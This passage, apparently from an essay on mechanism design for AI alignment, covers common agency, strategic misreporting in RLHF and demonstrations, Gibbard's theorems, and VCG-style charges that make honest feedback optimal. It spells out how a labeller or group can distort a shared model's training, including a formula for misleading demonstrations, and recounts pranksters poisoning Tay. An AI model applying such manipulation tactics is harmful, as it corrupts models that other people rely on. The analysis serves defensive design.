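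A principal is willing to pay until winning leaves it no better off than losing for free:

$$0.5 + \ln(m - c) = \ln m \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = m\,(1 - e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.393\,m$$

So each would pay up to about 39 per cent of what it has. If the hospital has 100 and the clinic has 10, their limits are 39.3 and 3.93. The clinic offers its full 3.93 for short answers, and the hospital only has to match it. The provider would get 3.93 either way, but it gives long answers because the hospital is willing to pay more. If the hospital has 10 and the clinic has 100, the clinic matches the hospital's offer of 3.93 and the provider gives short answers.

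| Hospital has | Clinic has | Hospital would pay up to | Clinic would pay up to | Answers | Provider gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 39.3 | 3.93 | Long | 3.93 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.93 | 39.3 | Short | 3.93 |

Both outcomes are Pareto efficient. In the first row, if the AI switched to short answers, the hospital would lose 0.5 in utility, and getting its 3.93 thousand dollars back would restore only 0.04. Direct payment from the clinic wouldn't be enough either, because the hospital would want about 62 thousand dollars to accept short answers and the clinic has only 10 thousand.

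In this example, only wealth affects how much each principal would pay. If they had quasilinear utility instead, moving money from one principal to the other would not have changed the answers. Dixit and colleagues compare this to the Coase theorem, according to which bargainers reach the same decision whoever starts out with the money, provided wealth doesn't affect how much they would pay for it.

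If the clinic's stake in short answers were 5 instead of 0.5, it would offer up to 9.93, nearly everything it has, and would still lose. The hospital would need a stake of only 0.05 to beat the clinic's original stake of 0.5, since it would pay up to 4.88. An observer who knew only that the outcome was efficient couldn't tell which of the two cared more.

### Principals who run out of money

The clinic in the example could offer $9,000 but would rather keep the money, so it hasn't reached a limit on what it can pay. Limits that do bind cause a separate problem. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) notes that much work on transferable utility assumes they don't bind.

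Ko gives a simple example in which two principals can each pay an agent at most 2. Action A is worth 6 to principal 1 and 1 to principal 2, action B is worth 1 and 6, and the agent cares only about money. Each principal offers 2 for its preferred action, so the agent is indifferent. Usually the losing principal would break the tie by offering one more cent, but here both are already offering the most they can.

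In the 1997 model, when the agent is indifferent, each principal may name the action it wants, and an equilibrium requires them all to name the same one. These two principals never name the same action, so the game has no equilibrium and the efficiency theorem does not apply. Dixit and colleagues say that a truthful equilibrium exists, but their claim evidently needs some further condition on the limits.

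Ko fixes this by assuming that a principal at its payment limit can't rely on ties being broken in its favor. An equilibrium then always exists, but it may be inefficient. In another of Ko's examples, each principal can again pay at most 2, and the values are as follows.

| Action | Value to principal 1 | Value to principal 2 | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 2 |

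Principal 2 offers its entire 2 for A, and principal 1 offers nothing because it likes both actions equally. The agent gets 2 either way and may well choose B. If it chose A, principal 2 would have 4 instead of 1 and nobody would be worse off. Principal 1 could get the agent to choose A by offering one cent for it, but has no reason to do so.

Efficiency returns if the principals have what Ko calls deep pockets, meaning that a principal who paid up to its limit would be worse off than if it got its least favourite action for free. Even a principal with a small budget can meet this condition, as long as the limit doesn't prevent an offer it would otherwise want to make. The clinic, which has 10 thousand dollars, would qualify if it could spend more than 3.93 thousand. Ko's later *A Note on Budget Constraints and Outside Options in Common Agency* (2017) finds that none of Bernheim and Whinston's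 results holds in general once budgets bind. For example, a game may have a coalition-proof equilibrium but no truthful one.

A principal with nothing to pay can only offer zero for every action, so the agent chooses as if that principal didn't exist. Truthful bidding leads to efficient outcomes because the offers carry information about what each principal wants, and an offer of zero for every action carries none. The theorem therefore doesn't really cover people who have nothing to give up. Whether giving feedback counts as giving something up is a separate question.

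### People who do not lobby

Efficiency in Proposition 4 covers only the principals and the agent, so an outcome that is efficient for them can be inefficient once everyone else is counted. Dixit and colleagues also consider a government whose utility rises with the total contributions it receives and with the utility of every individual, whether or not that individual lobbies. The government might care about individuals' utility for ethical reasons, to win the next election, or to prevent riots. They show that in a truthful equilibrium, this government chooses a policy that is Pareto efficient for the whole population, holding the lobbies' payments fixed.

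The reasoning is much like the main proof. Suppose another policy would help one person and hurt nobody. If that person belongs to a lobby, the lobby would pay more for the better policy under its truthful schedule, and the government could collect the difference. If the person doesn't lobby, the government gains directly, because it cares about that person. In both cases, the government would already have switched to the better policy.

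This protection is weak. Suppose the provider of a shared model can write its answers in plain words or in jargon. The hospitals that pay don't mind which, but the patients, who pay nothing, struggle with the jargon. A provider that cares only about money might use jargon anyway, and the outcome would still count as efficient for the players. If the provider cares about patients even slightly, it will use plain words. But suppose jargon saves the hospitals 100 dollars, and the provider would give up no more than 50 dollars for the patients' sake. The hospitals can then offer the provider more than 50 dollars to use jargon, and it will accept. That outcome is Pareto efficient for everyone, including the patients, because a switch to plain words would cost the hospitals money. The theorem guarantees bystanders only that an agent with a little concern for them won't harm them for no reason.

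### When every lobby loses

Dixit and colleagues apply the theory to a small country that trades at world prices. The government can tax or subsidise goods, and it can also give particular individuals a lump sum or take one from them, in an amount that doesn't depend on anything they do. Taxes on goods are wasteful because people change what they buy and make to avoid them, which they can't do with lump sums. The lobbies' contributions stay out of the public budget and go into a political fund, which might pay for a re-election campaign or a dictator's palace.

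Since the government cares about everyone to some degree, it uses its tools efficiently. It therefore leaves prices alone and uses only lump sums, both to earn contributions and to look after people who don't lobby. Dixit and colleagues warn that this seemingly favorable result about lobbying leaves out who gets the gains.

An invented example with three people shows what happens. Each starts with 100 dollars, and each person's utility is the logarithm of their final income. The government's utility is the sum of the three people's utilities plus $\ln(20 + c)$, where $c$ is its total contributions. The results in a truthful equilibrium, rounded to the nearest dollar, are:

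| Who lobbies | Income of each lobbyist | Income of each other person | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 100 | 0 |
| One person | 174 | 49 | 29 |
| Two people | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| All three | 80 | – | 60 |

When there is only one lobby, it keeps the whole gain from its deal with the government. It offers just enough for the government to accept, which leaves the government with the same utility as if nobody had lobbied. Dixit and colleagues attribute this power to the assumption that a lobby makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. If the two sides bargained instead, they would share the gain.

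Lobbyists lose their power once there are two of them. Suppose that each receives a transfer of 10 and contributes 30, while the third person pays a tax of 20. If one lobbyist stops contributing, the government can replace that lobbyist's transfer of 10 with a tax of 20 and give the resulting 30 to the other lobbyist. On a truthful schedule, the other lobbyist hands back every extra dollar it receives, so its contribution rises to 60. The government still has its 60, and all three people still have 80. Because the government loses nothing when a lobbyist stops contributing, neither lobbyist can gain anything by threatening to do so. In effect, they bid against each other until they offer a full dollar for every dollar of transfers.

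Proposition 5 states this for two or more lobbies. The outcome is the same as if the government could move public money straight into its political fund, restrained only by its own concern for the public.

The lobbies are in a prisoners' dilemma: each does what is best for itself, and all end up worse off. In the example, everyone has 100 if nobody lobbies. If one person lobbies alone, that person gets 174 and the others fall to 49. A second person can then do better by lobbying too, and both end up with 80. The third person also has 80, without lobbying. The result is still Pareto efficient, because returning each person to 100 would cost the government its 60 dollars of contributions.

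The government's advantage depends on the lobbies being good substitutes for each other as sources of money. Lump sums make them perfect substitutes. If the government can only use tariffs or production subsidies, it has to make up for a lost contributor by raising the rates that favour the others, and the waste grows faster than the rates. Each lobby therefore has some bargaining power and keeps part of the gain.

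The government's advantage also disappears when the lobbies have no conflict over transfers. Boultzis describes a federation of identical states that lobby for federal money and then each contribute to a shared good, such as public safety. A state that receives more money spends more on the shared good, and the other states spend less. As a result, each state's welfare depends only on how much money the states have in total, so no state has a reason to pay for a transfer and the federal government collects nothing.

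In the model of Dixit and colleagues, organised groups may unanimously prefer wasteful policy tools, namely distorting taxes and subsidies, to direct transfers. The country produces less under these tools, but the lobbies keep some of what they win. In the working-paper version, Dixit and colleagues predict that lobbies able to make a binding agreement in advance would give up direct transfers and lobby only for distorting taxes and subsidies. Gary Becker's 1983 theory of pressure groups implied instead that such groups would all favour the least wasteful tools, because they could then get the same results with less effort.

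## Unpaid feedback as a vote

Suppose three groups share a model, and the provider has to choose between two ways of training it, X and Y. Two of the groups would each gain 2 from X and nothing from Y. The third would gain 9 from Y and nothing from X. The provider asks each group to score both options from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the higher total. If each group reports its actual gains, Y wins 9 to 4.

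But groups pay nothing to give a high score, and a group that prefers X can never hurt X's chances by scoring it higher. Giving 10 to the favourite and 0 to the other option is a weakly dominant strategy, which means it never does worse than any other report and sometimes does better. When all three groups follow it, X wins by 20 to 10, and total surplus is 4 instead of 9.

If the groups can make payments, neither small group would offer more than 2 for X. In the truthful equilibrium of a menu auction, the third group pays 4 to match their combined offer, gets Y and gains 5 net.

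When scores are free, the provider learns only which option each group prefers, so the choice becomes a majority vote. Changing the cap on scores wouldn't help. If the third group stood to gain 900 from Y, X would still win, even though it would produce less than half a per cent of the available surplus.

Choosing between two responses is even more like voting, because a click doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one to the other. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't determine which response has the highest average reward.

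Pooled comparisons are also subject to a voting paradox, even when every rater is honest. Suppose one rater ranks long answers over medium over short, another ranks medium over short over long, and a third ranks short over long over medium. Two out of three then prefer long to medium, two prefer medium to short, and two prefer short to long, which is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward model can match the majority's choices only if there is no such cycle, because scores always rank the answers in a single order. Sums of money do too, so a menu auction doesn't have this problem.

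According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), RLHF on pooled comparisons implicitly uses a voting rule called the Borda count when raters differ in ways the developer can't see. Under this rule, a response scores well if it wins often against all the others. A rater who understands this can lower the score of a favourite response's closest rival by always voting against that rival, even when the alternative is worse.

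### The misreport that pays

In the model of Sun and colleagues, each group submits its own reward model, which provides much more information than a click because it gives every possible response a score of at least zero. The scores must either have a maximum of 1 or add up to 1, which limits exaggeration in the same way as the cap of 10.

Sun and colleagues proved that if the provider charges nothing, honesty is almost never a group's best policy. A group that values all responses equally has no reason to lie. But if it values some more than others and sees at least a little value in every one, it has a misreport that beats honesty whatever the other groups report. It understates the value of its least-liked response and, if the scores must add up to 1, adds the difference to its favourite.

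For example, suppose two hospitals of equal size value three kinds of answer as follows.

| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Emergency hospital | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The starting model gives short, medium and long answers equally often, and the penalty for departing from it is the KL divergence with $\beta = 0.2$. If both hospitals are honest, the trained model gives medium answers 58 per cent of the time and each of the others 21 per cent, and the cancer centre gets a value of 0.52. If the cancer centre reports 0 for short answers instead of 0.1, it gets 0.56. If it also reports 0 for medium answers, it gets 0.64, and long answers become the most common, at 55 per cent. The emergency hospital's value falls from 0.69 to 0.48, so it loses more than the cancer centre gains.

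A group that already gives its least-liked response a zero can't use this trick, so Sun and colleagues have a further theorem for that case. It gives a test for whether changing the score of some response $z$ would help. With the KL penalty, the test comes down to the sign of

$$r_i(z) - v_i$$

where $r_i(z)$ is what the response is really worth to group $i$ and $v_i$ is the average reward the group gets from the trained model. The group gains by overstating anything better than its average and understating anything worse. When the maximum score is 1, honesty can be optimal only if every response that the group values strictly between 0 and 1 is worth exactly its average, which would be a coincidence.

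Taken to its conclusion, this logic implies that the group's best report replaces its original scores with a 1 for every response that beats the average it ends up with and a 0 for every response that falls short. That report is an approval ballot, in which voters mark the candidates they can accept. The provider asked for a detailed account of each group's values but has reason to expect only a list of the responses each group approves.

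These theorems don't measure how much a group gains by lying, and a small group among thousands would gain very little. They also don't cover the cruder lie of overstating the group's size. Sun and colleagues conclude that the provider has to charge for influence, and they tested their charge on Llama 2 models with simulated misreports.

### How much damage one labeller can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who compare responses, as real raters do. Each response has known features, and each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of them. A strategic labeller answers as if they had different weights.

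In one example, a labeller gains by faking a dislike. One labeller cares only about trial evidence and another only about the dose. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on evidence and 0 on dose. A has the higher total reward, 1 against 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike seeing the dose as much as they like evidence, A's reported total drops to 0.5 and B's stays at 0.75, so the provider picks B and the first labeller gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie works under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off labeller instead of the total.

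Lying can harm the group much more than it benefits the liar. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this for a method that adds up cautious estimates of everyone's rewards. In their example, all labellers but one want answer A. The remaining labeller gets a tiny benefit from B, which also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. By claiming to care enormously about this feature, that labeller gets B chosen, and nearly all the welfare is lost.

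This is a worst case, and it depends on the other labellers reporting honestly. Their preferences are weak, so together they only just balance one labeller who reports the maximum. If they exaggerated too, A would win easily.

### Gibbard's theorems

A method for combining feedback is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without payments, a strategyproof method with $k$ labellers can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable welfare, even with unlimited data.

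The proof turns the training method into a voting rule. For any election with $k$ voters, it treats each candidate as a response the model could give, and each voter as a labeller who values their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and the rest at close to 0. The winner is the response the training method chooses when run on these labellers. If no labeller could gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying in the election.

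Few voting rules ensure that no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's 1973 theorem, which Mark Satterthwaite also proved, shows that if such a rule involves no chance and at least three candidates can win, it must be a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite.

So a strategyproof training method without randomness must either obey one labeller or have at most two responses it can ever choose. Both kinds of method can choose very poor responses. If the method obeys one labeller, that labeller's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, while that labeller's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The favourite is then worth 1 in total, and the second choice is worth nearly $k$. If the method can choose only two responses, everyone may prefer a third.

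Randomness is of limited help. Under Gibbard's 1978 theorem, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over simple rules, each of which either chooses between two fixed candidates or lets a single voter choose, possibly from a menu of lotteries. Suppose ten labellers each have a different favourite, worth 1, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. The shared choice is worth 9.9 in total, but drawing a labeller at random and obeying them never selects it, and achieves a total of about 1.

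The proof does not cover some of the rules that Gibbard's theorem allows. For example, the provider could draw a labeller at random and toss a coin between that labeller's top two responses. This rule is strategyproof and would pick the shared second choice half the time. But the bound seems to hold, because if each labeller has a hundred private favourites, all about as good as the shared choice, no rule of this kind can pick the shared one often.

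The limit of $1/k$ applies to the worst case, and many cases are better. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof. In the opening example, the vote achieves 4 out of 9, more than the worst-case limit of one third for three labellers.

### Learning from demonstrations

The same theorems apply when people show an AI system what to do instead of rating it. In an assistance game, a system tries to serve a person whose goals it has to infer. Fickinger and colleagues extended this to many people with different goals, each of whom demonstrates a behaviour before the system acts for all of them. If people care mainly about what the system does afterwards, Gibbard's restrictions apply to every procedure that gives each person a best strategy regardless of what the others do.

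Fickinger and colleagues showed that an effective misleading demonstration is easy to find when the system uses a common method, imitating the average features of all the demonstrations. With $N$ people, someone who wants the average to reach a target should demonstrate $N$ times the target, minus the sum of what the others demonstrate. The hospital that asked for 500 words to get 300 was following this formula. Even in more complicated settings, a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration.

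In a simulation on a small grid, honest demonstrations worked best for the demonstrator when the other person valued something the demonstrator also liked, but misleading ones did better when the other person wanted something the demonstrator had no interest in.

Fickinger and colleagues also found a way around Gibbard's theorem. A person who demonstrates a task by doing it is affected by the result. For instance, someone who teaches a self-driving car by commuting in it would get to work late if they demonstrated a bad route. Let $\beta$ now stand for how much the person cares about the demonstration itself, compared with what the system does later. In the simplest case, everyone takes a single action and rewards are whole numbers no larger than $M$. A person who demonstrates dishonestly then loses at least $\beta$ and can gain at most $M$ from the system's later behaviour. If $\beta$ is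 larger than $M$, dishonesty always leaves them worse off.

Smaller consequences for the voter also reduce manipulation. When three people vote on three options by plurality, with ties broken at random, a third of the possible preferences are open to manipulation. If each voter also receives the reward of the option they named, with $\beta$ at 1, the share falls to a ninth. Pressing a thumbs-up button has no such consequences, so $\beta$ is zero and Gibbard's theorem applies in full.

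### Making the vote harder to manipulate

The impossibility results assume that people can have almost any preferences. Under narrower assumptions, some rules make honesty optimal. Suppose three hospitals want 100, 200 and 300 words, and the provider trains for the median request, which is 200. The third hospital gains nothing by asking for 500, because the median stays at 200. Asking for less than 200 would move the median further from the 300 words it wants.

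Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this idea to training. Their method, the pessimistic median, fits separate feature weights to each labeller's comparisons, so the provider must know who gave which answer. It then takes the median weight for each feature across labellers. Because the fitted weights are uncertain, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

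The method requires that the model can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. This is a strong assumption, since adding trial evidence to an answer, for instance, usually makes it longer. If the assumption holds, the best policy turns a feature fully up when its median weight is positive and fully down when it is negative. With an odd number of labellers, this is a majority vote on each feature, and exaggerating a weight doesn't change a labeller's vote.

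With perfect knowledge of the reported weights, honesty would be exactly optimal. With real data, an estimate can land on the wrong side of zero by accident, so a labeller with a mild preference may gain by overstating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain is at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeller, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when labeller $i$'s comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours less well. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The comparisons have to cover every behaviour the model could learn, including bad ones, because a lie might lead to any of them.

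The bound on lost welfare has two parts. The first scales as $k\sqrt{d/n}$, so if the number of labellers $k$ doubles, each must make roughly four times as many comparisons $n$ to keep this part constant. The second scales as $\sqrt{d/k}$, so it shrinks as the number of labellers grows. It comes from using the median weight instead of the average.

This last part is doubtful because the proof assumes that the median and the average of a large sample are close, which is true if preferences are spread symmetrically but not in general. In a large population with the same proportions as the opening example, two thirds prefer X by 2 and one third prefers Y by 9. The average preference is for Y by about 1.7, while the median preference is for X by 2, however many labellers the provider hires. The pessimistic median would therefore choose X. It removes the reward for exaggeration by ignoring how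 much people care, so it does badly in the same cases as an ordinary vote.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside how to estimate preferences and ask which rules for combining reported preferences are strategyproof. Under one such rule, people vote separately on every choice the model will face, and only the side each person takes counts. Another is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly drawn participant.

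Ordinary RLHF can amount to a random dictatorship if labellers never make mistakes and each one's share of the labels is the same for every comparison. In the earlier case, where the cancer centre supplies three quarters of the labels and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, a model that started out indifferent would give long answers 75 per cent of the time, as if the provider had drawn a label at random and followed it. Neither hospital can gain by picking anything other than its true favourite. A smaller $\beta$ brings the result closer to a majority vote.

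Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe strategyproof rules in general. Each participant in effect gets their favourite model from a menu that depends only on what the others report. A VCG payment puts a price on each model in that menu. Without prices, participants choose their favourite whether they prefer it slightly or strongly.

### Weighting raters by their record

Another reply relies on many raters coming back. If a provider gives more weight to raters who have been accurate, a rater who lies now may lose influence in the future. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) develops such a scheme for questions whose answers the provider can check later, such as whether a road was congested.

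In each round, every worker reports a probability that one of two responses is correct. The provider averages these reports using the workers' current weights and trains the model on the result. Once it learns the truth, it multiplies each worker's weight by

$$1 - \alpha\,(q - o)^2$$

where $q$ is the reported probability, $o$ is 1 if the response was correct and 0 if it wasn't, and $\alpha$ sets how harshly the provider punishes errors. With several questions in a round, it uses the average squared error.

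Penalizing the squared error gives workers a reason to report honestly. If a worker believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$, the expected squared error is $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The worker controls only the first term, which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. Other penalties can reward lying. In an example from Hao and Duan, a worker gets a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for a larger error. A worker who believes 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 by reporting that belief, and 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

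Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the provider's total squared error minus that of the best single worker in hindsight. After $T$ rounds with $N$ workers, regret is at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. With 50 workers, the bound is about 0.19 per round after 500 rounds and 0.019 after 50,000. They show that the common method of estimating reliability from agreement between workers encourages workers to side with the majority, and that Hedge, a standard learning rule, rewards overconfidence. They also show that taking the median report never learns to rely on the best worker, because it doesn't use workers' past accuracy.

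In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90 per cent of the total weight after 500 rounds. When the provider could hear from only one worker per round, it chose the best one nearly 80 per cent of the time after 2,500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to detect whether a radio channel was in use. Over 20 rounds, their scheme corrected more of the original model's mistakes than any of the five alternatives.

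The scheme works because a radio channel is either in use or not. The cancer centre's preference for long answers is neither right nor wrong, so the provider has nothing to check it against. Hao and Duan also assume that workers want weight or pay for its own sake. A hospital that wanted a particular model could build up a good record on checkable questions, then use the resulting influence on questions that nobody can check.

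*Users as Annotators* (2025) suggests a way to judge users' feedback without knowing the right answer. The provider shows a user responses from two models, one of which it knows to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's response. This should identify careless users, but it would also reduce the influence of anyone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style. That is a serious fault if the purpose is to learn what different people want.

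### Do real raters misreport?

There is little direct evidence that people exaggerate their ratings to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite two kinds of misreporting in other settings. Weather forecasters tend to overstate the chance of rain, which Hao and Duan interpret as an attempt to gain influence. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, have lied about their background to qualify for better-paid work. Neither group was trying to change what a model would do. The experiments by Sun, by Fickinger, and by Hao and Duan used computed or simulated misreports, so they show that lying would work but don't provide evidence that people do it.

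Among hired raters, carelessness is probably a bigger problem than strategic answering. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) is about annotators who save effort by answering at random when nobody monitors them. A hired rater has little to gain from answering strategically, since each answer is one among many thousands and somebody else will use the model. A hospital that will rely on the model for years has a much better reason to work out which answers change the model's behavior.

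The closest real case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from users' messages. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the pranksters sent extreme messages, which is like exaggerating a preference, and sent many of them, which is like voting many times. The pranksters knew that Tay was learning from them, and sending another message was free. But Tay learned from conversation, not ratings, so it is only weak evidence about how people behave when a developer asks them to compare two answers.

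## Charging for influence over a model

If groups exaggerate because they face no charge for it, a provider can introduce one. Sun and colleagues propose charging each group for the loss its participation causes the others, which makes honesty each group's best policy.

The provider's training objective stays the same. In symbols, this total welfare is

$$W(\theta) = \sum_i w_i v_i(\theta) - D(\theta)$$

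Here $\theta$ is a possible model, $w_i$ is the size of group $i$, $v_i(\theta)$ is its members' average reward, and $D(\theta)$ is the penalty for departing from the starting model. Let $W_{-i}$ be the same total without group $i$'s term. Let $\theta^*$ be the model trained on everyone's reports, and $\theta_{-i}$ the model the provider would have trained if group $i$ had stayed away. Group $i$ pays

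$$p_i = W_{-i}(\theta_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\theta^*)$$

The first term is how well the others could have done without group $i$, and the second is how well they actually do. The charge is never negative, because $\theta_{-i}$ is by definition the best model for the others.

This is a VCG payment adjusted to include the penalty $D$. The standard VCG rule counts only participants' preferences, and $D$ is not one of them, so Sun and colleagues in effect assign it to an extra participant who always reports truthfully and pays nothing. The general form is called an affine maximiser payment.

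To see why honesty is optimal, subtract the charge from the group's value:

$$w_i v_i(\theta^*) - p_i = \left[w_i v_i(\theta^*) + W_{-i}(\theta^*)\right] - W_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$$

The bracket is total welfare, with group $i$ counted at its true values. The last term depends only on what the other groups report, so group $i$ can't affect it. The group therefore wants the provider to pick the model with the highest total welfare, and reporting honestly gets the provider to do that, whatever the others report. An honest group also never loses by taking part, as long as its rewards aren't negative.

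In the earlier example of the two hospitals, the charge means that the cancer centre no longer gains by lying:

| Cancer centre reports | Value it gets | Charge | Value minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its true values | 0.521 | 0.175 | 0.346 |
| 0 for short answers | 0.560 | 0.217 | 0.343 |
| 0 for short and medium answers | 0.641 | 0.390 | 0.251 |

The larger lie gives the centre an extra 0.12 in value but costs it an extra 0.21. If both hospitals are honest, the emergency hospital pays 0.302, more than the centre does, because it reduces the other hospital's value by more.

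Unlike a bidder in a menu auction, a group needs to know only its own preferences. Sun and colleagues present the scheme as a way to share the cost of training, but the charges depend on how much the groups hinder one another, not on that cost, and need not add up to it.

### Why other charges would not work

Sun and colleagues prove that a provider has very little room to choose a gentler charge that still makes honesty optimal. If the trained model changes smoothly with the reports, as it does with the KL penalty, any other charge that does this differs from theirs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

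If a small change in a group's report raised its charge by less than it raised the group's value, the group would misreport. If the change raised the charge by more, a group whose true preferences matched the new report would submit the old one instead. So the rule has to set how much the charge changes at each small step, and adding up the steps gives the difference in charge between any two reports.

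Group sizes complicate the argument because a hospital can't move gradually from 100 staff to 101. The proof avoids this problem by using a group that likes all responses equally. Such a group has no effect on training whatever size it reports, so its report connects the different sizes.

The provider can still add a flat fee or give a rebate. But if it also wants no charge to be negative and no honest group to lose by joining, the charge can never be lower than the one above, and in some cases it can be only slightly higher. The method also needs an objective that splits into one term per group. The objective of training for the worst-off group, as in MaxMin-RLHF, does not split this way.

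Real reward models contain errors. If the provider's version of a group's scores is off by at most $\epsilon$ on any response, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. With an error of 0.01, a hospital with 300 staff can gain at most 6 by misreporting, while the most it could get from any model is 300.

### The tests on Llama 2

Sun and colleagues tested the charge on a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In one game, a group that wanted harmless answers shared an assistant with a group that wanted humorous ones. In the other, two groups shared a model that summarised Reddit posts. One group wanted summaries that were faithful to the post, and the other cared about their general quality. A reward model represented each group's preferences. The groups had 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. To save computing, Sun and colleagues trained one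 model on each reward, blended the two models in various proportions, and let the provider choose the best blend.

They tested two kinds of misreport. A group could overstate its size, which requires no knowledge of the other group. Or it could report

$$\beta r_1 + (1-\beta) r_2$$

where $r_1$ is its own reward, $r_2$ is the other group's, and $\beta$ is above 1. With $\beta$ at 1.5, the group reports one and a half times its own scores minus half of its rival's, so it has to know what the rival wants. Both misreports got the group a model it liked better. Both also raised its charge by more than the improvement was worth, so honesty left the group best off in every case.

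The more informative finding is that simple lies work on a real language model. The other finding was almost certain in advance, because the theorem guarantees it whenever the provider picks the best model from a fixed list. No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether a hospital's managers would understand the charge well enough to stop gaming it.

Working out $p_i$ requires the model that the provider would have trained without group $i$. Ten hospitals therefore need eleven training runs, and a chatbot with a billion users could never do this user by user. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

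- The provider can look for the best model for the others among the versions it saved during the main training run. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects which versions exist, so honesty is no longer strictly optimal. Sun and colleagues think the effect would be too complicated for a group to exploit.
- The provider can start a run without group $i$ and stop it early. Honesty remains optimal, but the final model may suit the others better than the unfinished one does, and then the provider owes group $i$ money.

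They have no measure yet of how much efficiency either shortcut loses.

The scheme also requires a complete reward model from every group, but most people give feedback only through clicks. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) computes VCG payments from pairwise choices. A planner asks each participant $K$ well-chosen questions, estimates that person's costs from the answers, and uses the estimates to make the decision and set the payments. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves it. The paper tests the method in simulations of a local electricity market where households are paid to shift their use of appliances.

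This is hard to apply to AI feedback because Landolt and colleagues assume that the planner knows how randomly each person chooses. A rater who picks the long answer 73 per cent of the time may care a little and choose carefully, or care ten times as much and choose carelessly. The payments should differ between these two cases, but the planner can't tell them apart from the clicks alone.

### Selling influence over answers

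A provider can also leave the groups' training unchanged and charge for influence over a particular answer. Dütting and colleagues started this research in 2024 with the token auction, and the buyers it considers are mostly advertisers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In a token auction, bidders compete to influence that distribution. A simple version averages the bidders' preferred distributions, weighted by their bids. If an airline bids 3 and a hotel bids 1, the airline's distribution gets three quarters of the weight.

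A higher bid moves the text towards the bidder, but Sun and colleagues point out that the design doesn't deal with bidders who misreport what they want the text to say. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, add that control over individual tokens doesn't guarantee a coherent answer.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads*, apply the same idea to images. Several brands can share one image, and a brand that bids more gets more of it. The system generates several candidate images and keeps the one with the highest total value. To set each brand's charge, it generates images again without that brand and compares how well the others do. The calculation is the same as for a shared model, but generating images again takes far less computation than repeating a training run. The more candidates the system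 generates, the less a brand can gain by lying.

### LLM-Auction

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Auction*, put the bids into the training objective. They work for Alibaba's shopping platforms, Taobao and Tmall. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the reward for a response $y$ is

$$R(y) = \sum_i b_i \hat{f}_i(y) + \lambda\,\Omega(y)$$

where $b_i$ is advertiser $i$'s bid, $\hat{f}_i(y)$ is the predicted chance that the user clicks on its ad in that response, and $\Omega(y)$ is a penalty for too many ads or bad formatting. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. This is much like RLHF, with a click predictor in place of the reward model. The provider alternates between updating the predictor on new clicks and training the model to prefer high-scoring responses.

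The prompt lists the candidate ads and their current bids, and the bids vary randomly during training. The model learns to respond to bids in general, so it doesn't need retraining when an advertiser changes its bid.

Zhao and colleagues prove that with the best possible training, a higher bid never reduces an advertiser's expected clicks. That is enough for a truthful charge to exist, but calculating it would mean summing over every response the model could give. They settle for a first-price rule: an advertiser pays its bid for each click. Advertisers that maximise profit then bid less than a click is worth to them. In equilibrium, setting aside bids at the edge of the allowed range,

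$$b_i = v_i - \beta\,\frac{A_i}{V_i}$$

where $v_i$ is the value of a click, $A_i$ is the expected click rate, $V_i$ measures how much that rate varies between possible responses, and $\beta$ is the weight on staying close to the original model. With $\beta$ at 1, a click rate of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1, an advertiser that values a click at 10 dollars bids 7. It bids lower still when its bid has less effect on the text.

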